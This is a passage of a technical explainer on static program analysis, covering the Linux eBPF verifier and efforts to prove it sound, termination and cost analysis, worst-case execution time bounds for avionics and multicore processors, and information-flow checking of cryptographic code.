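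Suppose a program reads an unknown byte from a packet and masks it with 6, which is 110 in binary. Masking keeps the bits where 6 has a 1 and clears the rest. The program then reads two bytes from an 8-byte buffer, starting at the masked value, i. Since i cannot exceed 6, its interval is [0, 6]. Its tnum is xx0, where x marks an unknown bit, and contains only 0, 2, 4 and 6. The interval is enough to prove that the read stays inside the buffer, because it ends at 6 + 2 = 8 at the latest, so the verifier can accept it. The tnum also proves that i is even, which matters on processors that require two-byte reads to start at even addresses. If the mask were 7, i could be 7 and the read could run past the end of the buffer, so the verifier would reject the program.

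The five domains exchange information, as in the reduced product used for the loop that counts in threes, but the exchange is limited. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* that the verifier tightens an interval using only the tnum's smallest and largest members, and tightens a tnum using only the leading bits that the interval's two ends share. On the branch where i is greater than 4, the interval becomes [5, 6]. Both ends begin with a 1 in the position worth 4, so the tnum becomes 1x0, which contains 4 and 6. These two members do not tighten [5, 6], although 6 is the only number in both the tnum and the interval.

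### A budget of one million instructions

Astrée joins the descriptions from different paths and uses widening to finish analyzing a loop. The eBPF verifier mostly follows each path separately and analyzes an ordinary loop one iteration at a time. It skips the rest of a path if an earlier check already covers the current state. On the loop that counts in threes, this takes 34 iterations and gives the exact exit value, 102, without a "multiple of 3" domain.

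This precision can take a lot of computation. Twenty independent tests in a row create more than a million paths (2^20) to analyse, unless the verifier can skip most of them. The kernel therefore limits the verifier to one million analysed instructions, counted over all paths, and rejects any program that exceeds the limit. If the counting loop ran to a billion instead of 100, the verifier would reach the limit long before the end of the loop, and Linux would reject the program even though it is safe.

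In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues found 72 code changes in three popular eBPF projects that developers had made only because the verifier rejected a safe program. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program to fit the verifier's limits. In 22 others, developers had to get the compiler to produce code that the verifier could analyze. BMC, which speeds up a data cache, needed seven eBPF programs for a job that naturally takes two.

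### Agni checks the verifier's arithmetic

The kernel developers wrote the verifier's transfer functions by hand in C, without a formal specification or a proof that they were sound. A group at Rutgers University built a tool called Agni to check them. Agni checks the soundness condition for transfer functions, here for an operation f on two numbers, such as addition, and the C code g that computes its effect on descriptions:

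if x₁ ∈ γ(a₁) and x₂ ∈ γ(a₂), then f(x₁, x₂) ∈ γ(g(a₁, a₂)),

for all numbers x₁, x₂ and all descriptions a₁, a₂. Each description combines all five domains, and a number must fit every one of them. Agni translates the kernel's C code into logic automatically, then asks a solver to find numbers that break the rule. If the solver proves that there are none, the code is sound for every possible input.

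Vishwanathan and colleagues checked 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19 and found 27 previously unknown bugs. Unrelated patches had since fixed all of them. In about 97% of cases, they could also generate an eBPF program of at most three instructions whose real behaviour contradicted the verifier's description.

The transfer functions for the 64-bit and 32-bit versions of bitwise "and", "or" and "xor" remained unsound when checked in isolation. All six sometimes copied unsigned bounds into the signed interval when converting them to signed numbers reversed their order. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, the bits for 200 mean −56 when read as a signed number, so the unsigned interval [100, 200] would become [100, −56], which contains no numbers.

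No actual program could trigger this fault, because every transfer function ended with the same refinement step, which tidied the descriptions before the next function received them. Agni could therefore prove the newer kernels sound by assuming that all inputs had passed through this step. But a later change to the step could have exposed the fault, and proving each operation together with the step was becoming very slow. Shachnai and colleagues measured how long it took to check all the operations of a kernel version, first with each operation and the shared step in one formula, then with separate formulas.

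| Linux version | One formula | Separate formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14 | about 2.5 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.9 | about 4 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.13 | about 10 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.19 and 6.3 | about 36 hours | under 15 minutes |
| 6.4 to 6.7 | unfinished after weeks | under 15 minutes |
| 6.8 | unfinished | under 30 minutes |

The separate proofs can be combined only if each transfer function is sound on its own, so the group had to repair the six faulty ones first. Their patch copies the bounds if they are still in order after the conversion and otherwise allows the full signed range. The kernel's maintainers accepted the patch. The group has since extended the checks to a test release of Linux 7.1.

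### What "proved sound" leaves out

Agni's proof covers value tracking, which means the arithmetic, logical and comparison operations on numbers in registers. In Linux 5.19 this was roughly 2,100 lines of code. *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (Sun and Su, 2024) reports that the whole verifier has about 20,000 lines. The rest tracks what kind of memory each pointer refers to and what the program has stored on its stack, and decides when the verifier can safely skip a path. Agni does not check any of this, nor the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code.

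Sun and Su tested the whole verifier without writing a specification. They generated a program that the verifier accepts, ran it and recorded the values in its registers. Then they changed the program so that it performs a forbidden operation if a register holds its recorded value. A correct verifier must reject the new program, because the first run showed that the value can occur. If the verifier accepts it, its description of the values the register can hold must have left out the recorded one. To avoid adding a separate test for every register, Sun and Su combined the recorded values into one number by simple arithmetic and tested only that number.

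In one month they found 15 previously unknown bugs. Twelve could make the verifier accept unsafe programs, and three made it reject safe ones. One bug was an incorrect type conversion that lost the sign of a number stored on the stack. When a program stored −1, whose 64 bits are all ones, the verifier recorded the upper 32 bits as zeros. Two of the bugs let a user with limited eBPF permissions take full control of the machine, and one of these had been in the kernel for four years.

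Six of the 15 were in range analysis, which Agni was supposed to have covered. Sun and Su point out that a formal specification can be incomplete or differ from the implementation, and that the verifier keeps changing. Their method is a form of testing, so it cannot rule out further errors, but it tests the code as a whole, including the connections between components that separate proofs leave out.

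Another gap in Agni's check involves code that can never run. If the program in the earlier example checks that i, an even number between 0 and 6, is greater than 2 and then less than 4, no run can pass both checks, because only 3 would and it is odd. The interval [3, 3] and the tnum xx0 are each valid, but no number fits both. Agni's formula only requires the verifier to keep every possible value, so when there are none, the formula holds whatever the verifier does next.

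In one case described by Vishwanathan and colleagues (2026), a register could only hold 15, but an older version of the verifier used only its interval, [0, 15], and so analysed a branch for values up to 10. Combining the interval for that branch with the tnum gave [15, 10]. Because the lower bound was above the upper bound, the verifier reset the register to "any value" and went on analysing a branch that could never run. This did not make it accept unsafe programs, but it could make it reject safe ones. In one incident, after a server restarted, its networking software, Cilium, could not load valid programs, which cut off an entire cluster of machines.

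The remedy uses a new operation, tnum_step, which finds the smallest member of a tnum above a given number in a fixed number of steps. An interval [L, U] and a tnum overlap exactly when L belongs to the tnum or the next member after L is at most U. For [3, 3] and xx0, 3 is not a member and the next member is 4, so the two do not overlap and the verifier can drop the branch. The full check across all five domains slowed verification by 1.48% on average. The group proved tnum_step correct for 64-bit numbers with a solver and for every width in the proof assistant Lean, and Linux has adopted the operation.

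### Machine-checked proofs and an AI-assisted check

A solver can prove statements about 64-bit numbers automatically, but multiplication is often too hard for it. Earlier attempts to prove tnum multiplication sound with a solver got no further than 8 bits. In *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*, Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath (2026) instead used the proof assistant Rocq to write proofs that hold for numbers of any width. They also designed a more precise multiplication algorithm, which Linux has used since version 6.18.

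Suppose a program multiplies 3 by a two-bit number whose low bit is 1 and whose high bit is unknown. The number is 1 or 3, so the product is 3 or 9. The old algorithm turned the unknown bit into two unknown bits in the product and treated them as independent, so its result allowed all eight odd numbers from 1 to 15. The new algorithm computes the product in both cases and takes the tightest tnum that covers 3 and 9, which contains only 1, 3, 9 and 11. For 8-bit numbers, the new algorithm gives the best possible tnum in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one.

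The Rocq proof applies to a slightly different C program from the one in Linux. The kernel passes a tnum to a function by copying it, which the proof tool doesn't support, so Edamana and colleagues verified a version that passes pointers instead. The two versions use the same algorithm, and the kernel could call the verified one through a thin wrapper, but no machine-checked proof yet covers the exact code that Linux runs.

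In *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier*, Khalili and Cauli (2026) used a language model to do much of the work of checking a different eBPF verifier. This verifier is part of DPDK, a library for fast network processing outside the kernel. The model read the source code, picked out 27 functions that track ranges and wrote the setup code for conventional verification tools. When those tools found a counterexample, the model explained it and proposed a fix, and the tools checked the fixed code. The first results took about three hours, and the project has found more than 15 bugs.

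The tools checked only that the lower bound of every range stays at or below its upper bound, which is a much weaker property than soundness. A transfer function that returned [0, 0] for every input would pass the check but be useless as an analysis.

A bug in the verifier's division code shows what a check like this can miss. The tools found that dividing the most negative 64-bit number by −1 overflows, and the model proposed a special case to avoid it. But DPDK programs only divide unsigned numbers, so the verifier's code for signed division described an operation the programs never perform. The proposed fix satisfied the property but left this mismatch in place, because nobody had asked the tools to compare the verifier's division with the division the programs perform.

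### The argument that verification is untenable

Even a perfect verifier would check only part of the code that runs. eBPF programs do much of their work by calling helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions written in C that look up data, change packets or take locks. The verifier checks the arguments of each call but does not analyse the helper's code. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) argues that these calls undermine every guarantee the verifier gives.

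Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and their number was growing by about 50 every two years. More than a third of them could call at least 500 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly, and one could call 4,845. Developers keep adding helpers partly because the verifier's restrictions make it hard to write the same code in eBPF. Making the verifier stricter therefore moves more work into helpers, which it doesn't check.

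Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022 and found 40 security-related bugs in eBPF, 18 in helpers and 22 in the verifier. They also crashed the kernel with a program that the verifier had accepted. The program passed a helper a data structure that contained an invalid pointer, and the verifier had not checked the structure's contents.

In their other demonstration, Jia and colleagues wrote a program that ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that programs should hold only briefly. The verifier accepted it. The program nested calls to bpf_loop, a helper that runs a piece of eBPF code a given number of times without requiring the verifier to follow every round. They calculated that deeper nesting would keep it running for millions of years. One call allows up to 2^23 rounds, or about 8.4 million, so three nested calls allow 2^69 rounds. At one nanosecond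 per round, those would take more than 18,000 years.

The verifier is correct that the program terminates, but that doesn't help anyone waiting for the machine to respond. The one-million-instruction budget doesn't prevent the wait, because it limits the verifier's work and limits the program's running time only when the verifier follows every loop iteration. A useful guarantee would have to bound the program's worst-case execution time, including time spent in helpers.

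Newer designs can stop loops while the program is running. KFlex, another system for extending the kernel, inserts points into each loop where the kernel can cancel the program. Linux has added a loop instruction, may_goto, that counts iterations at run time and leaves the loop when the count reaches a limit. These designs remove the need to prove that a loop ends by itself, but the exit must be safe, because a program that stops while holding a lock can freeze everything else that needs the lock.

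The evidence about helpers is strong, and better value tracking would not fix the problems it shows. The claim that verification is "untenable" is harder to establish, because a count of the bugs that got through doesn't show how many unsafe programs the verifier rejected, and any alternative would also have to let programs call the kernel.

### Better proofs or checks at run time

One response is to keep verification but move it out of the kernel. Windows does this with PREVAIL, an abstract interpreter that runs as a protected process. It uses the domain of zones, which records limits on the difference between two variables, such as x − y ≤ 4, and it can analyse loops without following every iteration. A crash in the analyser does less damage outside the kernel, but Windows still depends on its analysis being correct.

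Many safe programs depend on relations between variables. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. Linux stores the range [0, 800] for both the start and the length of the second record, adds the two ranges to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program. Zones cannot express the fact that the start plus the length is at most 800 either, because it concerns the sum of two variables and not their difference. The octagons in Astrée could express it, but they are slow and would add a lot of code to the kernel.

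The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), presented at the SOSP conference in 2025, gets such facts from outside the kernel. When the verifier cannot prove that an access is safe, it produces a formula for the case in which the program reaches that point and the access is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula is contradictory. If the solver succeeds, the kernel checks its proof and the verifier continues with the improved description. The proof for the two records has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, produces the proofs when the program is compiled. Cai and colleagues report that the two systems let Linux accept thousands of safe programs that it previously rejected.

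BCF reduces false alarms but does not address helpers or long-running loops. Rex, which shares several authors with the "untenable" paper, drops the verifier. Developers write kernel extensions in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and may not use Rust's "unsafe" features. Checks at run time cover what the compiler cannot prove. They stop a program that accesses memory outside an array or uses too much of the stack, and a timer interrupts one that runs too long. Rex records the locks and other resources a program takes so that it can release them if it has to stop the program early. Jia and colleagues found that Rex extensions ran at about the same speed as eBPF ones.

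Rex's trusted base is different from eBPF's but no smaller. It includes the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier, and Rex's own runtime and library. Rex programs still call the existing helpers. They do so through wrappers that check types and sizes, but a bug deep inside a helper is still dangerous. Developers mainly gain convenience, since they no longer have to rewrite safe code to satisfy a separate analyser.

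Neither Rex nor eBPF now tries to contain a hostile program. Linux and its major distributions have moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. In the Rex paper, Jia and colleagues give several reasons, including continuing verifier bugs and speculative execution attacks, which static analysis cannot fully prevent. The change suggests that kernel developers have limited trust in the verifier to stop an attacker. Most people who can load these programs now have administrator rights, so the verifier mainly protects the kernel from their mistakes.

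### Who checks the checker

BCF was meant to let the kernel use a powerful solver without trusting it, since the kernel checks every proof. But this makes the proof checker part of the trusted base. BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalise it. Some of its algebraic rules were false for fixed-width numbers, and certain steps accepted the proof's stated conclusion without checking it. The group showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

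Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. They also proved that its C code has no memory errors and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, so a huge certificate cannot tie up the kernel. Keel loaded the same real-world programs as BCF's checker, rejected the forged proofs, and was 1.3 times as fast overall. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the formal description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, and the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula. Keel cannot detect that the verifier has written the wrong formula, and will accept a valid proof of it.

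In 2015, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Xavier Leroy and colleagues presented Verasco, an analyser with a machine-checked proof of the whole tool. Like Astrée, it uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors in C programs. Its developers proved in Rocq, then called Coq, that if Verasco raises no alarm, the program has no such errors. The theorem covers the domains, the way they exchange information and the treatment of loops. Verasco also works with CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof. The guarantee therefore carries over from the source code to the compiled program, a step for which Airbus needed separate evidence.

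For its most complex domain, Verasco splits the work as BCF does. An unverified program does the difficult calculations with systems of linear inequalities and produces a certificate for each result. A verified checker then uses the certificate to check the result.

Verasco does not support recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and its developers first tried it on programs far smaller than Airbus's flight-control software. Its theorem also depends on the formal definition of C, Rocq's proof checker, and the tools that turn the verified code into an executable program. Nobody has produced a comparable proof for the Linux verifier. Kernel developers change the verifier with every release, and a hand-written proof would have to change with it. Agni avoids this problem by extracting its formulas from the current source code, but it covers only value tracking.

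## Limits on running time and other resources

People often confuse three claims about a program's running time. Termination means that every run eventually stops. A step bound is a number of steps that no run exceeds, often given as a formula in the input size. A time bound is a limit in processor cycles or milliseconds for one program on one type of hardware.

A program that picks any positive integer, however large, and counts down to zero will always stop, but no single step bound covers every run. Even a step bound doesn't determine the running time, because the same instruction can take a few cycles or more than a hundred, depending on what ran before it. The nested eBPF loops have a step bound but could run for thousands of years. An aircraft's control software needs a time bound, since a correct command can arrive too late to be useful.

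### Proving that a loop stops

The decreasing quantity in a termination proof is its ranking function. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Static Analysis*, defines it as a function that gives every program state a value. Take this loop, where x is an integer:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
```

The value of x is a ranking function because each round lowers it by 1 and the loop stops when it reaches 0. In the division program from Urban's course, which repeatedly subtracts b from r, r is a ranking function if b is at least 1. If b is 0, the program has no ranking function.

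An abstract interpreter can find ranking functions by working backwards from the program's exit. States at the exit get the value 0, states one step earlier get 1, and so on. Since this counting may never finish, a widening step guesses a formula that fits the values found so far. Urban explains that a guess may at first be too low, or may cover states from which the program never stops, and that the analysis continues until it has removed both kinds of error. The result can have several cases, as in her example of a loop that doubles x, flips its sign and adds 10:

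```
while x >= 0:
    x = -2 * x + 10
```

| Starting value of x | Rounds until the loop stops |
|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |

Starting from 3, x becomes 4, 2, 6 and then −2. It goes up and down, but the number of rounds left falls by one each time. The table is therefore a ranking function, and it also shows that the loop never takes more than four rounds.

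For the program that picks an arbitrary integer and counts down, no natural number is large enough to be the value of the starting state. The starting state can instead have the value ω, an ordinal larger than every natural number. The first step lowers the value from ω to some natural number, and the countdown starts there. This proves termination without giving a bound on the number of steps.

A termination proof also depends on how the analyser models integers. The loop `while i <= n: i = i + 1` stops if integers can grow without limit. On a machine where signed 32-bit integers wrap round, it runs forever if n is 2,147,483,647, because that is the largest value i can hold.

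Termination remains hard to prove for ordinary C programs. Fathi, Purandare and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization*, attribute the difficulty to loops that affect one another and to inputs that the analyser can't predict.

### When an attacker chooses the input

A program that can run forever is a security problem if an outsider can make it do so. Moussaoui Remil and Urban (2026), in *Termination Resilience Static Analysis*, divide a program's variables into untrusted ones, which an outsider may control, and trusted ones, which the program sets itself. A program has termination resilience if, for every sequence of untrusted inputs, at least one run terminates. Here is a program without it, adapted from their paper:

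```
x = input()
z = 10
while z >= 0:
    z = z - x
```

An attacker can make the loop run forever by entering 0 or a negative number. The analysis shows that requiring x > 0 is enough to prevent this, so the programmer knows which check to add.

Suppose the program picks a number c from −2 to 1 and repeats z = z + c while z is at least x. The loop may never end if c is 0 or 1, but it ends for every x if c is −1 or −2. The attacker therefore cannot force the loop to run forever, so the program has termination resilience.

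The analysis computes ranking functions backwards, as before, but treats the two kinds of variable differently. For an untrusted input, every possible value must lead to a state that already has a rank, and the analyser takes the highest of those ranks. For a trusted choice, only one value needs to lead to such a state, and the analyser takes the lowest rank available.

Moussaoui Remil and Urban tested their tool, FuncTion-TR, on 62 C programs that can run forever, with average lengths of 20 to 25 lines. They labelled the starting values as trusted or untrusted in every combination, which produced 278 test cases. An ordinary termination analysis has to raise an alarm on all of them. FuncTion-TR proved termination resilience for 180, cutting the alarms by almost 65%. In a separate experiment, they checked 62 alarms by hand and found that 58 were real.

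The 65% is the share of alarms that a developer could give lower priority, not the share of programs that are safe to run. A program with termination resilience can still hang after an unlucky internal choice. An attacker may also find an input that makes it run for a year, which the definition allows because the run eventually ends. The tool does not yet fully support pointers, bitwise operations or recursion, and it assumes that integers never overflow. Its results also depend on the tool itself being correct, and a talk called *Termination (Resilience) Analysis, and Bugs in Its Implementation* ends with bugs that the developers found in it by accident.

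### Step bounds as formulas

A cost analyser tries to produce a formula for the number of steps in terms of the input's size. CiaoPP, which began as a tool for logic programs, and COSTA, which analyses Java bytecode, do this with recurrences, equations that express the cost of a call through the cost of smaller calls. This simple program reverses a list:

```
reverse([])           = []
reverse(first : rest) = append(reverse(rest), [first])

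append([], ys)        = ys
append(x : xs, ys)    = x : append(xs, ys)
```

To reverse a list, it reverses everything after the first element and then appends the first element to the end. Count each function call as one step. If its first list has m elements, append takes m + 1 steps. Let R(n) be the number of steps needed to reverse n elements. Then R(0) = 1. For a longer list, the program makes one call to reverse, reverses the other n − 1 elements, and spends n steps appending, so

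R(n) = 1 + R(n − 1) + n.

The solution is R(n) = n²/2 + 3n/2 + 1, or 5,151 steps for 100 elements.

The recurrence depends on reverse(rest) having exactly n − 1 elements. This isn't explicit in the code, so the analyser has to infer it as a size invariant. Ferrara and colleagues list abstract domains for both data sizes and computational cost among CiaoPP's components.

The same method can bound memory use if the analyser counts list cells instead of calls. Reversing n elements this way creates n(n + 1)/2 cells, or 5,050 for 100 elements, although the final list needs only 100.

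Recurrences can give poor bounds when an operation is usually fast but occasionally slow. For example, a queue can be made of two lists, where the program adds elements to the back list and removes them from the front list. When the front list is empty, the program moves the whole back list across, one element at a time. A single removal can therefore take n + 1 steps, and multiplying this by n removals gives a bound of about n². But the program adds, moves and removes each element only once, so n insertions and n removals take at most 3n steps.

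Amortised analysis captures this by counting the later move of each element as part of its insertion. An insertion takes one step and saves one credit for moving the element across. Each insertion then counts as two steps and each removal as one, for a total of 3n. Resource Aware ML (RAML), a functional programming language with a built-in analysis of resource use, finds such credits automatically. It attaches an unknown number of credits to each part of a data structure, derives inequalities from the program, and gives them to a linear programming solver.

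Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is only two lines long, but it defeats the simple forms of both methods:

```
while b != 0:
    a, b = b, a % b
```

The remainder a % b is always smaller than b, so b is a ranking function and the loop takes at most b rounds. For 64-bit numbers, that bound can be as high as about 1.8 × 10^19, but the algorithm always takes fewer than 100 rounds. The numbers shrink by at least half every two rounds, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input.

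An analyser cannot derive the logarithmic bound from a recurrence if it has established only that b falls by at least 1 in each round. RAML's standard polynomial bounds don't help either, because a constant is too small for some inputs and any other polynomial grows at least as fast as b. Someone has to supply the fact about halving or build it into the analyser, as the Astrée team did with the ellipse for digital filters.

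### From machine code to a time bound

AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, also makes aiT, an analyser that computes bounds on worst-case execution time. Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues describe in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program* how Airbus used aiT on two safety-critical programs. One of them consists of 24 tasks that a clock starts repeatedly in a fixed order until the aircraft's power goes off. The program is not meant to terminate, but each task must finish before the next clock tick.

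Airbus used to measure small pieces of code, each under the worst starting conditions, and add up the results. This worked on older processors, where an instruction always took the same time. The newer PowerPC MPC755 keeps recently used memory in a fast cache and works on several instructions at once, so an instruction's time depends on what ran before it. This made it hard to find the worst starting conditions for each piece, and the totals were too high to use.

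Measuring whole tasks doesn't give a bound either. Some engineers add a margin, such as 20%, to the longest measured time, but TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* points out that nothing guarantees the chosen inputs produced the worst case. *Verifying Timing Behavior by Abstract Interpretation of Executable Code* (2005) notes that code added to record times can also change the cache's contents.

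aiT starts from the executable file instead of the source code. This takes the compiler out of the trusted base but adds a detailed model of the processor. The tool decodes the instructions and reconstructs the control-flow graph, which shows where execution can go after each instruction. If the program computes the address of a jump while running, the user may have to list the possible targets.

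Next, an interval analysis bounds the values in registers and the addresses that each instruction can access. aiT uses these ranges to rule out impossible branches and to find the maximum number of iterations of simple loops. It can't bound a loop's running time without this maximum, so users must supply it when aiT can't find it.

### The cache, the pipeline and the costliest path

Suppose a loop runs for ten rounds. Each round takes 5 cycles, plus another 100 if the loop's code is not in the cache. Without cache analysis, the bound must include the extra 100 cycles in every round, which gives 10 × 105 = 1,050 cycles. If the cache is large enough to keep the code after the first round loads it, the true limit is 100 + 10 × 5 = 150 cycles.

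To prove this, the analyser keeps an upper bound on the age of each memory block. A block's age is the number of different blocks the program has used since it last used that one. If the cache holds four blocks and always discards the least recently used, a block of age 3 or less must still be there. Where two paths meet, the analyser keeps the higher bound, so it treats a block as present only if it must be present on both paths.

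At the start of the loop, this join combines the path from outside, on which the code may not be in the cache, with the path from the previous round, on which it is. The analyser must then assume that the code may be missing, so the bound stays at 1,050. It gets 150 only if it treats the first round separately from the others. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems*, similarly give a block one age for its first use and another for its later uses inside a loop.

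A pipeline analysis then uses the results of the cache analysis to compute the longest time each basic block can take. A basic block is a stretch of code with no jumps into or out of the middle. The analyser has to follow every state the pipeline could be in. It can't choose one and add a fixed allowance, because in some code the time difference between two starting states keeps growing.

Finally, aiT finds the costliest path by integer linear programming. The unknowns are the numbers of times that each block runs. Suppose that each round of a ten-round loop takes either a fast branch of 8 cycles or a slow branch of 30. If f and s count how often each branch runs, the solver maximises

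8f + 30s, subject to f + s ≤ 10,

and the answer is 300 cycles. If another part of the analysis shows that the slow branch can run only once, the extra constraint s ≤ 1 lowers the answer to 9 × 8 + 30 = 102. A full program has many more unknowns, with equations requiring execution to enter each block as often as it leaves.

### How close the bounds are

Airbus engineers had to give aiT some information by hand, in annotations. For example, the programs look up sines and cosines in a table at a position that depends on a floating-point number. aiT did not calculate with floating-point numbers, so it could not determine which addresses the program would read until the engineers gave it the table's range. The code generator had copied such routines into the program many times, so the engineers wrote another generator to produce the annotations. A wrong annotation can make the computed time too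 short, and Souyris and colleagues planned to check for such errors.

They could not publish the running times themselves, but they compared aiT's bounds with measured times. The table also includes AbsInt's published results for other programs.

| Program | Processor | Bound above measured time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, 24 clock-driven tasks | MPC755 | about 25% | Souyris and colleagues |
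| Airbus, tasks read from configuration tables | MPC755 | about 50% | Souyris and colleagues |
| Volvo construction vehicles | C16x | 16% | AbsInt |
| Engine throttle control | ST10 | 3% | AbsInt |
| Short numerical routines | ARM7 simulator | 5% | AbsInt |

These percentages compare aiT's bounds with the longest measured times, so they may overstate how far the bounds exceed the true worst case. If the longest measured time is 4 milliseconds and the bound is 5, the true worst case could be anywhere between them. Souyris and colleagues attribute at least part of the 50% gap to the difficulty of creating near-worst conditions for the measurements. On its page, AbsInt calls the gaps "overestimation" and omits the 50% result. Both Airbus bounds were still far below those from the old method, and the bounds for the program with configuration tables fitted its time limits.

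The analysis of that program took an average of 12 hours for each of 256 tasks, or 128 days on a single computer. Airbus could spread the work over many machines because the tasks are independent. Memory was a bigger concern, since some tasks needed nearly all of the 3 gigabytes available.

Souyris and colleagues say that aiT's principles are sound but that nobody can formally assess whether the tool itself is. They planned to compare its processor model with the manufacturer's manuals and to check that recorded runs fell within the set of runs aiT had computed.

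### Several cores sharing memory

All of this applies to a processor with one core. In a multicore processor, programs run at the same time on different cores and often share a cache, memory and the connections between them. *AMC 20-193 Use of Multi-Core Processors (MCPs)* (2022), from the European aviation regulator EASA, uses the term "interference channel" for a hardware property through which one program may disturb another.

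Suppose the ten-round loop shares its cache with another core. If that core can push the loop's code out between any two rounds, all ten rounds may have to load it, and the bound goes back to 1,050 cycles. If the analyser proves that the other core makes at most two accesses that could push the code out, the loop loads its code at most three times, and the bound is 3 × 100 + 10 × 5 = 350 cycles.

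Proving such a limit requires knowing when the other program runs and what it accesses. Zhao and colleagues explain that tracking every possible combination is too slow, so earlier analyses used pessimistic shortcuts, such as assuming that one access from another core could affect every use of a block. Their method accounts for each block's age and the number of accesses. On benchmark programs, it reduced estimated interference by 52% and overall time bounds by 9% on average.

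Newer work still relies on such shortcuts. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (2026) starts by counting every access to the shared cache as a miss. It then assumes that two programs interfere whenever they might need the same cache block during overlapping periods, even if their accesses could never collide. This keeps the analysis sound but loosens its bounds.

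A sound analysis may be impossible for some chips because outsiders don't know enough about the hardware. Rapita Systems, a company that sells measurement tools, argued in 2019 that manufacturers keep important design details secret and sometimes don't understand their own chips' behaviour. It also claimed that static bounds for some multicore processors had been more than 200 times the measured figure. That number deserves little weight, because the company has a commercial interest in the comparison and doesn't name a study. The argument about missing hardware details is stronger, because without them nobody can show that a processor model covers everything the chip does.

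Rapita instead creates interference by running programs on the other cores, and measures how much the task slows down. This avoids errors in a processor model, but the result is still the longest observed time, and an untested combination may take longer.

Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors*, call timing verification "still very challenging" and say that the best method depends on the processor. They work at AbsInt, but they include tracing of real runs among the established techniques. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) proves a limit on interference and gives a workload that reaches it. The proof applies only if someone has separately shown that the hardware meets its assumptions, which is again a problem for undocumented chips.

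Designers can make the analysis easier by restricting how programs use the cores. Ruiz's *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* recommends assigning each task permanently to one core, with fixed priorities and simple rules for how tasks wait for one another. An operating system can also limit how many memory accesses each core makes in a given period. In the loop example, a limit of two accesses by the other core would justify the bound of 350 cycles without analyzing the program running there.

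## Keeping secrets out of outputs and timing: cryptographic code

A program can finish well within its time limit and still reveal a secret if its exact running time depends on that secret. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) cites attacks that recovered a private key from the OpenSSL library over a network, and others that recovered complete AES keys from the traces a program left in a shared cache.

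A program has no such leak if it satisfies noninterference, so that changing the secret never changes what an observer can see. Write P(s, p) for what the observer sees when program P runs with secret s and public input p. Noninterference then means that

P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p) for all p, s₁ and s₂.

Many analyses, including the one in *Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (Tiraboschi, Rezk and Rival, 2023), compare two runs only if both finish. They therefore ignore anything an observer could learn from a program that never stops.

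Suppose that a run with the secret 7 returns 1. The program may always return 1, or it may do so only when the secret is positive. Both programs produce exactly this run, so the run cannot refute noninterference. A second run with the secret −7 that returns 0 does refute it. Here are both programs:

```
def always_one(secret):
    if secret > 0:
        y = 1
    else:
        y = 1
    return y

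def is_positive(secret):
    y = 0
    if secret > 0:
        y = 1
    return y
```

If the observer sees only the returned value, `always_one` is safe and `is_positive` leaks whether the secret is positive.

### Following tainted values

Taint tracking marks the secret inputs, then every value that the program computes from a marked one. The Linux eBPF verifier similarly tracks kernel addresses that untrusted programs must not reveal, and some designers of language-model agents track untrusted data this way. Information can flow explicitly, as in `y = secret`, or implicitly, when a secret decides whether an assignment happens. *Symbolic Abstract Heaps for Polymorphic Information-flow Guard Inference* (Berthier and Khakpour, 2022) gives one-line examples of each. In `is_positive`, y receives only the constants 0 and 1, so tracking only explicit flows misses the leak.

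A tool that watches a single run could also mark whatever the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret. But if the secret is negative, `is_positive` skips the assignment and y stays unmarked, even though a result of 0 reveals that the secret is not positive. *Calculational Design of Information Flow Monitors* (Assaf and Naumann, 2016) explains that an observer can learn something from the absence of an action the other branch would have performed.

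A static analyser can read both branches. If the condition depends on a secret, it marks every variable that either branch may change. This catches `is_positive` but raises a false alarm on `always_one`, because the rule ignores the values the branches assign.

### Running two copies

Self-composition turns noninterference into an ordinary safety property. The tool builds a product program from two copies of the original with renamed variables, gives both copies the same public inputs but separate secrets, and adds a check that their outputs agree. For `always_one`, both outputs are 1 in all four combinations of branches, so even an interval analysis can prove that the check never fails. For `is_positive`, the secrets 1 and 0 produce the outputs 1 and 0, a counterexample that a developer can reproduce.

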